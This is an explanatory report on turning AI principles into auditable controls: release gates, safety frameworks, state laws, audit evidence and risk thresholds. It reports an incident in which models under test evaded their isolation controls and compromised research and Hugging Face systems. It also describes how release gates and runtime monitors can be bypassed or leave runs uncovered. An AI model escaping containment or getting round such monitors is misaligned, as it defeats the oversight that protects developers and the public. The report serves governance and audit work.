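# Operational AI governance: turning principles into auditable controls, and why few organisations have done it

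## What an operational AI governance framework is

An operational AI governance framework is the set of requirements, controls, named decision-makers, records and checks through which an organisation applies its stated principles about artificial intelligence (AI) to its daily work. A company's release process can show what "operational" means. Suppose a company says on its website that it "deploys AI safely", but no step in releasing a model depends on that statement, even if its staff are careful and believe it. At a rival company, the release software will not publish a model until a named executive has approved that exact version and the system holds a record of its safety tests. A sceptic can ask the rival for the approval and the test record, but can do little to check the first company's claim except ask its staff whether it is true.

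### The basic terms

A principle, such as "We deploy AI safely", is a general statement of what AI development should respect, such as safety or fairness, without specifying what anyone must do. A requirement is precise enough that two competent people would agree on whether the organisation has met it, even if they disagreed about whether it set the right standard. A hypothetical example is "No model version reaches customers until the head of safety has signed a record showing that it scored below 20 per cent on our biological-weapons test."

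A control is a technical or human step that enforces a requirement or detects a breach of it. Here, the control is the release software that checks for the signature and the test record and blocks the release if either is missing. As it runs, it records who signed, for which version, how often it blocked a release, and whether anybody overrode it. These records are the operating evidence. In an audit, people who do not run the control examine that evidence, perhaps by picking twenty releases from the past year and checking each for the signature and the test record. Assurance is a statement, justified by evidence, that the organisation's controls are adequate and working, which it can then give to its board, a customer or a regulator.

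Each of these depends on the one before. Software cannot enforce the word "safely", so somebody has to write the requirement first. Without a control, meeting that requirement depends on busy people remembering it in the week of a launch. If the control keeps no records, an auditor cannot tell whether it works. Without an audit, the only assurance is the word of the managers who run the controls. Even when every step works as designed, the company will release a dangerous model if 20 per cent is the wrong figure. Assurance therefore has to cover whether controls are adequate as well as whether they work.

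### From ethics guidelines to safety frameworks

AI governance began with principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for documents containing ethical principles for AI and found 84, of which 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

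The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others cared about the use of data, the limitations of the system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Only 24 of the 84 documents were directed at the issuer's own members or employees, whereas 27 had several audiences and 13 named none, so few had the form of instructions to the people doing the work. The number of sets of principles still kept growing. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, cite a count of over 160 and describe a persistent gap between principles and practice.

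A more specific kind of document, the safety framework, appeared in 2023. It is a published policy on how a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea came from METR itself, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the first such policy dates from September 2023, when Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most safety frameworks are built around a threshold. The company names in advance a level of capability that would be dangerous, tests its models against it, and promises stated safeguards if a model reaches it.

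In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023), the UK government recommended defining such thresholds by "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree whether a model had met one. This is nearly the definition of a requirement given above. The government also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of observations to detect every identified risk reliably.

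Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, jointly committed to the practice at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and assign roles and resources for the work. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies committed to much less on outside scrutiny, promising only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks and in checking whether a company follows its own framework.

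Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published safety frameworks. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six as having published no framework, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Publication alone is a weak measure of a framework's quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of each company's framework.

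### The laws that now refer to safety frameworks

Companies were writing AI safety frameworks before legislators took them up. According to a finding in California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice passed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

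Four instruments matter most for what follows.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties have applied since August 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

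New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same list of topics as California's, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each one, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Developers can now register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

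Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. But its framework duties start only on 1 January 2028, along with the first American legal duty on large developers to commission independent audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The state laws address only a small part of what the ethics guidelines covered. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. Fairness and privacy fall outside that definition. CSIS notes that the EU code also covers societal harms such as large-scale manipulation.

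The state laws also don't set the level of safety that a developer must reach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the company chooses the standards and methods in its framework, and the law then requires the company to follow them. A materially false statement about compliance is a violation in itself, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. A precise framework is much easier to enforce than a vague one, because a company that has promised only "appropriate" measures can hardly break its promise. The law may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since a prosecutor could hold each precise sentence against them.

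The federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### Why frontier developers are a special case

The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The American state laws use a fixed threshold instead. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that more efficient training could produce a risky model below the threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change it.

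Unlike such a developer, a hospital that buys an AI product to summarise patients' notes cannot change what the model learned. It can still manage the risks by deciding where to use the product, training its staff, demanding documents from the supplier, or switching the product off.

A frontier developer creates the hazard and possesses it before anyone else does. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS credits the episode with reviving the White House's interest in frontier safety. The restriction limited who could use that ability, but the ability already existed on Anthropic's computers.

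A release gate like the one in the opening example therefore comes too late to be the only gate. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system is leaked or stolen, or if it does damage during use inside the company. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In practice the company would also need gates before a large training run, before staff get access to a new model, and before anyone copies its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

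The developer also knows more about the hazard than anyone outside, because it holds the training data, the unreleased versions and the test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and recommended that the state "trust but verify". Verifying is hard when the auditor starts out knowing less than the developer and depends on it for access. Operating evidence matters more here than elsewhere, because a log made at the time is harder to reshape than a later explanation.

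### Five tests of engineering rigour

People who ask for "engineering rigour" in AI governance often leave the phrase undefined. In this report, it means that a rule is specified, traceable to a purpose, tested, kept under change control and open to independent checking. These five working tests are specific to this report, and none of the laws above lists them in this form. They apply to a rule and the control that enforces it, not to the model, and a rule can pass all five and still be too lax.

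A rule is specified when it meets the definition of a requirement. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework meets that definition, because anyone can settle a dispute by checking the dates. OpenAI's safety framework, in the passages that METR quotes, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a highly capable model. Two competent people could disagree about whether safeguards do that, so the phrase meets the definition only if another document defines what counts as sufficient.

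Traceability means that staff can trace a rule to the harm it should prevent, and a harm to the rule that addresses it. For example, Google DeepMind sets thresholds by first identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defining the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. Without this link, nobody can tell which rules have become pointless, and a risk can stay on a company's list for years with no rule to address it.

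Testing a control means checking whether it works, preferably by trying to get round it. At the company with the release gate, a tester might submit a model without a signature, then one with a signature but the test record of an older version, to see whether the software blocks them. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities is separate work, and a company can do a great deal of it without finding out whether a bad result would stop a release.

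Change control is the practice of recording each alteration to a rule, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it, before the new version applies. It matters because safety frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five date from February 2026 or later. A company might loosen a threshold because it has learned something, which is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, or because one of its models is about to cross it. Only a dated record of reasons lets an outsider tell which. SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for any material change, but allows them 30 days after the change to do so, so the public could learn of a looser rule after the company has released a model under it.

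Independent checking requires that people who do not answer to the managers being examined can get the records and reach their own conclusions. A published framework helps but is seldom enough, because the California and New York laws allow developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. An independent checker would need to see those unredacted texts and the logs behind them.

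## Turning a principle into a control that can be audited

Suppose a frontier developer adopts this principle: "We do not release a model with dangerous cyber capability, or use it ourselves, without tested safeguards." This is much narrower than "We deploy AI safely", but two competent people could still disagree about whether the company had followed it. They might differ over which capabilities are dangerous, whether last week's fine-tuned version is a new model, whether an engineer's experiment counts as use, and how well a safeguard must perform in testing.

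### From the principle to a requirement

The company could borrow its definition of "dangerous" from OpenAI. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, a model at the lower High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

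A definition doesn't settle what happens when the tests are inconclusive. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Only on 1 September, after more tests, did the company announce that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A requirement that covered only models with proven capability would have demanded nothing for those 25 days. Our hypothetical company therefore places the burden of proof on the people who want to use the model:

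> No computer may load a model version unless the register holds a signed record of our cyber tests on that version, run with the tools it will have. This record must be less than 90 days old. If the tests do not rule out critical cyber capability, the register must also hold a signed record showing that the safeguards stopped at least 99 per cent of the attacks in our test set. The head of safety approves both records.

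The 90 days and the 99 per cent are invented. A real company would have to defend its own figures and show that its tests measure what they should. But two people who disagree about whether the company met this requirement can now settle it by looking in the register.

### The gate and the evidence it leaves

The company stores its model weights in encrypted form, and the release gate is the software that releases the decryption keys. When an engineer or an automated job asks to load a model, the gate checks the records to decide whether to release the key. It refuses if a record is missing or the register is offline, which engineers call "failing closed". Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) found the same pattern in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, their review of 44 studies on building responsible-AI principles into working software. In several of the proposed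 systems, developers write rules as code, and the release software blocks a model when evidence is missing or cannot be verified.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a way to check that a control is complete. The control's designer fills in seven items: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, under what condition, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves and who owns it. Here, an engineer or job tries to load a set of weights, the condition is that the register holds valid records, and the gate allows or refuses the load. The evidence is a log entry, and the owner is the head of safety. If the company leaves the evidence and owner blank, the gate may still work, but an auditor will struggle to confirm that it does.

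| Record | What it holds | What an auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | A hash (a short code computed from the files, which changes if they change) | Recomputes the hash from the files that are actually running |
| Test record | The version, tools, tests, results and date, with the tester's signature | Checks that the tests came before first use, then reruns some of them |
| Approval | The approver's name, role and time of signing | Checks that this person held the authority on that day |
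| Waiver | The rule set aside, the reason, who agreed and an expiry date | Counts the waivers and checks whether use stopped when they expired |
| Refusal | Each request that the gate blocked | Looks for the same model running soon afterwards by another route |

Much of the right-hand column is re-performance, in which the auditor repeats a step independently instead of reading that somebody did it. The sample matters as much as the checks, because an auditor who picks twenty entries from the gate's own log will see only models that went through the gate. It is better to list the models that the machines ran last quarter and look for the approval of each one.

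Developers can also re-perform checks on themselves. OpenAI evaluated a new monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of earlier internal sessions, though an outside auditor would want to choose the sessions.

### Where the gate breaks

The hash is a poor guide to what counts as a new model. A training run saves many intermediate copies of the weights, each with its own hash, and compressing a finished model to cut running costs changes the hash again. Retesting every copy would be slow and mostly pointless. An engineer can also give an approved model a web browser and a code interpreter without changing the weights or the hash. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may draw out more. Its top cyber tier refers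 to a "tool-augmented model". The identifier in our example should therefore cover the tools and settings as well as the weights, and the company needs a written rule for which changes trigger a retest. Any such rule gives a team in a hurry a reason to split one large change into several small ones to avoid a retest.

Waivers are harder, because some are legitimate. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a released model, the company may need to ship a repair before the full tests finish. But if the manager responsible for the launch can grant the waiver, the gate is only advisory. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Executives who also answer for the company's commercial results make the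 final decision.

OpenAI's rule for accepting a model's remaining risk would help here. The company documents why it accepts the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An auditor can return six months later and check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

A rule can also contain its own exceptions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports. A release under that clause would comply with the framework, so it would not appear in a list of waivers unless the company chose to log it there.

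The owner may change as well. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a gate that depends on one team's signature needs a rule for what happens when the company reorganises that team. Without one, the gate will either block everything or accept a signature from whoever last edited its settings.

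Our draft requirement on internal use says that no computer may load an untested model, but nobody can test a model without loading it. The company needs a separate requirement for the test environment, and a recent incident shows that it can't be a formality. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran cyber evaluations on models with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm occurred during testing, before any release gate would have applied.

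Developers differ on whether models need scrutiny before internal use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes one answer in which outside safety tests came after broad internal deployment, and another in which the tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness came before it. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. An auditor could not tell from that phrase which internal uses the framework should have covered.

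OpenAI has since been moving its checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule at the time. By November, it had set out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

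The last weakness is that someone can bypass the gate. In our example, a researcher might keep an unencrypted copy of the weights on a research cluster, where it can be used without a key. Sampling approved releases would not reveal that copy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a real gap of this kind. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. To close such gaps, a company first needs a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 9 November 2026 announcement of Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

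### A good design and a working control

Auditors ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. A well-designed control would prevent or detect the breach if everyone used it as intended. It operates effectively if people and machines did use it that way throughout the period under audit. To judge the design, an auditor can read the rule, follow one model through the gate and look for gaps. To judge operation, the auditor needs a sample from many months.

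A control's design and its operation can fail independently. Our gate might have a flawless rule but fail in operation because the head of safety has given an assistant the signing key to avoid late-night requests. OpenAI's earlier monitors may have worked perfectly on every run they covered, but their design left other runs unmonitored.

OpenAI's replacement for that system is specific enough to audit. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, if the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". An auditor could calculate from the logs how many alerts met the first deadline. The second depends on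 people stopping their own colleagues' work, so an auditor would learn most from cases where the 30 minutes ran out and the run continued. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, which gives the company a lasting reason to narrow its coverage.

Some companies already buy assurance of this kind for their information security. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. Type I covers their design on a given date, and Type II also covers how they operated over a period. OpenAI cites Type II evaluations for its information security and privacy programme, which protects model weights and customer data. Those evaluations are useful evidence about protection against theft, but they provide little evidence about whether the company would hold back a model that failed its cyber tests.

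Controls differ from policies and guidelines. A policy requires staff to follow a rule, but it has no effect on someone who ignores it unless a control detects the violation. A guideline is advice, so an auditor cannot treat a departure from it as a breach. A runtime filter, such as software that stops a model from answering a request for an exploit, is a control, but it acts on single requests or actions while the model is running. It cannot be used to decide whether the model should be running at all. Conversely, Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance standard while its AI agent, a model that acts through tools, has no meaningful controls at runtime.

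### Mittelstadt's argument, seven years on

Turning a one-sentence principle into a working gate took about a dozen decisions that the principle did not settle. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) treats this as the central difficulty. Agreement on a principle does not justify the rules derived from it, because each step from principle to rule involves a new choice of values that needs its own justification. For example, everybody at a company might support "tested safeguards" while half of them think a 99 per cent threshold is reckless.

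By 2019, many sets of AI principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics, which lent them credibility. But Mittelstadt argued that principles influence doctors because medicine has supports that AI development lacked: common aims, professional norms, proven methods of translating principles into practice, and accountability. Frontier developers had not yet begun publishing safety frameworks when the paper appeared, so its premises need testing again.

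Mittelstadt claims that ethical decisions are competitive in AI but cooperative in medicine. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to act in their patients' interest, whereas companies owe their main duty to shareholders. This contrast still looks right for fairness or privacy. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because no developer gains from a model that attacks hospitals, and developers do sometimes make large sacrifices. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. But the pause was voluntary and OpenAI could choose to end it, and the clause about rivals' releases shows how competition can work against a shared aim. Mittelstadt's claim therefore still applies to catastrophic risk, though less strongly.

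Professional norms in AI have grown, though from almost nothing. Medicine wrote many of its rules after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Frontier developers now copy one another's safety frameworks to some extent, and the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to write new rules for itself within weeks. Medicine's codes, by contrast, bind the whole profession, and engineers need no licence to train a frontier model.

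The claim about translating principles into practice has held up best. Medicine does this through ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of precedents, which practitioners have tested and revised over generations. AI developers have many proposed methods but little evidence about which ones work in practice.

Accountability has changed most since 2019, when there was little beyond data protection law. California can now fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that evaluate its safeguards from the inside. California's fines fall on companies, whereas a negligent doctor can personally lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt would probably not object to penalising companies, because his paper urged a shift from the ethics of individual professionals to that of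 organisations, though it also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI.

Pinacho-Davidson (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* that outsiders still can't verify what happens inside the large developers, so auditors should concentrate on finished applications, where they can observe and measure harm. That is sensible advice for a bank that rents a model, but it doesn't help when a model breaks out of its developer's own test environment, because at that point there is no application to audit.

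Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on behaviour at work, in which the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. These studies covered workplace codes in general, not AI safety frameworks, but they are a good reason to work on the gate before refining the principle.

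### One principle, two incompatible controls

Companies may reasonably turn the same principle into different controls. Sometimes two reasonable controls cannot both be met, as has been proved mathematically for some definitions of fairness.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had correctly found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, in that about the same share of the people who got it went on to reoffend.

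Four quantities explain why. The base rate (p) is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend. The miss rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk. They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

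Suppose precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk (80% of reoffenders) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk (20% of all high-risk labels) | 100 | 40 |
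| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the high-risk label, although precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups. Two release gates could both enforce "our models treat groups fairly", one by blocking any model whose precision differs between groups and the other by blocking any model whose false-positive or miss rates differ. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect model can pass both gates. The company could cut group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent and keep precision at 0.8, but by the identity, the group's miss rate would then rise to 80 per cent.

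The conflict also arises in real data. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida, and the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. More engineering would not remove the conflict, because the choice depends on which error matters more and to whom. Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. An auditor can check that a named person made the choice and gave reasons, and that the gate enforces it, but the reasons cannot be derived from the mathematical identity.

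The cyber example has a similar but milder conflict. One rule requires safeguards to be on at all times to protect against misuse, but another requires testers to find a model's full capability, which means turning some safeguards off. A company can keep both rules only by stating where each applies.

### Catalogues and translation methods

Organisations can start from a catalogue instead of making all these choices from scratch. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes one with 48 controls, sorted by subject and function. Preventive controls stop a breach, detective ones reveal it, corrective ones repair the damage, directive ones set out what people should do, and compensating ones make up for a weakness elsewhere. The entries include an "Agent Kill Switch", "Supply Chain Vetting" and "Acceptance Threshold Governance". The wider framework has 187 links between these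 controls and 37 principles, and lists default owners and expected evidence for each phase of a system's life, according to Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure*.

Such a catalogue helps a company quickly notice omissions, such as having many preventive controls but no corrective ones. The links also make each control traceable to a principle, but a link shows only that somebody judged the two to be related. Neither description reports a test of whether organisations using the catalogue have fewer failures. To turn an entry such as "kill switch" into a working control, a company must still decide who may press it, how fast it must work and how often to test it.

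Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, make a similar complaint about lists of risks. They count at least 74 and say that almost all stop at naming the risk. Their company, the AI auditor Eticas, turns one risk into a graded test, which checks whether a model reveals personal data, here email addresses, from its context (the text it is working with). An early version of GPT-4 disclosed the address in 0 per cent of trials when given no example of a model disclosing data, 51 per cent after one example and 84 per cent after three. Eticas converts each rate to a severity score and grades the model on the worst, here an E, the lowest grade. An average of 45 per cent would have hidden the most useful finding, that a single example was enough to defeat the model's refusals.

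The thresholds again involve a judgement. Eticas gives disclosure its highest severity rating at rates of 60 per cent or more, but sets the threshold at only 30 per cent for leaks of memorised training data, because in those cases no user knowingly put the data at risk. This is the kind of separate justification that Mittelstadt asked for. However, the demonstration's rates come from a published benchmark, not a live audit, and Eticas calls its severity bands a first pass. It also keeps the thresholds for its other risks private, so outsiders can check its reasoning only for this example.

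Koch's method starts with an objective and determines where a control for it belongs. An objective suits automatic enforcement at runtime if software can observe what matters before the action, the rule is precise, little human judgement is needed, and a later review would come too late. Koch applies these criteria to an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule "Purchases above €5,000 require human approval" easily meets them, as does a list of approved vendors. Koch assigns the objective "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review, because it does not meet the criteria. The paper presents this as a design method and leaves empirical validation to future work.

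The field has little evidence from practice. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of the 44 studies they reviewed propose architectures or prototypes, while fewer show long-term use in production. One remaining problem, which they call the "policy-to-code gap", is that most methods still rely on a person to interpret a principle and write the rule by hand, and the rule goes out of date as laws and models change. Definitions also caused difficulty in the review itself. When two of the researchers judged from the full text which of 455 papers qualified, their agreement scored 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the conflicts by discussion.

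The records developers keep are also discouraging. One study in the review, by Foalem and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged technical data such as training metrics and rarely kept fairness measures or privacy settings, so an auditor would find the right tools installed but little evidence of how they were used. Another study, by Zampetti and colleagues, covered 53,925 open-source repositories and found that lightweight tools for tracking experiments were much more widely used than tools for monitoring a model after release. Open-source projects may differ from frontier developers, which have far more staff and money, but the pattern suggests that developers adopt tools that help with their current work before tools that would later help an auditor.

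Some objectives will remain hard to enforce automatically, however good the tools become. Koch lists fairness, proportionality, human acceptability and effects on society. At a frontier developer, the most important decision in the release-gate example also belongs on this list. OpenAI runs automated tests that indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold, but the conclusion also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, the company calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. A gate can block a release until a named person has recorded such a judgement with reasons, but it does not test whether the judgement is good.

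## Risk thresholds and the commitments tied to them

Developers set risk thresholds so that they decide how much danger to accept before anyone knows which model will reach the threshold or how much revenue will depend on releasing it. A company that waits for a model's test results will make that decision when withholding the model is most expensive.

### From a tolerance to a threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Simeon Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses three terms from risk management to describe how risk thresholds should work. A risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. No test measures the probability of a catastrophe directly, so the organisation needs measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. A key control indicator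 is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop.

An if-then commitment links the risk indicator to the control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches a stated value, called the risk threshold, the control indicator must also reach a stated value, or the company does not go ahead. The company chooses both values to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

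Every number in the following example is invented. A company expects 10 capable attempts a year at a biological attack by people using its model. If the model scores 20 per cent on the company's weapons test, the company estimates that its help adds 1 percentage point to each attempt's chance of success. Without safeguards, it would therefore expect 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one a decade. Its tolerance is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years. The safeguards can let through only one attempt in a thousand, so they must stop 99.9 per cent. With N attempts a year, an added chance p and a tolerance T, the general rule is:

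Share the safeguards must stop = 1 − T/(N × p)

The estimate of 10 attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because people who plan such attacks hide them.

| Capable attempts a year | Added chance of success | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 99.99% |

A tenfold error in the added chance has the same effect. The bottom row allows a hundredth as many failures as the top one, so it could require a completely different safeguard. Even without knowing which row is right, the company can reject a filter that stops 90 per cent of attempts, because it lets through ten times too many in even the most lenient row.

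Under the formula, the first threshold also has to be low. With 10 attempts a year, a model can go without safeguards only if it adds no more than 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success, so the company would need lower tiers for models that score well under 20 per cent. "Stop" has to mean stopping the whole attempt, however many requests the attacker makes. If a filter blocks 99.9 per cent of single requests and an attacker makes 1,000 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

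### Three disputed cases

Real commitments seldom include this arithmetic, and disputes about them have mostly been about their wording. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three such disputes from the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies.

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to the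 Midas Project that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that also show long-range autonomy. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it would make the safeguards depend on a risk indicator, long-range autonomy, that the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. If the text was a drafting error, OpenAI could have corrected it before the release and published its reasons.

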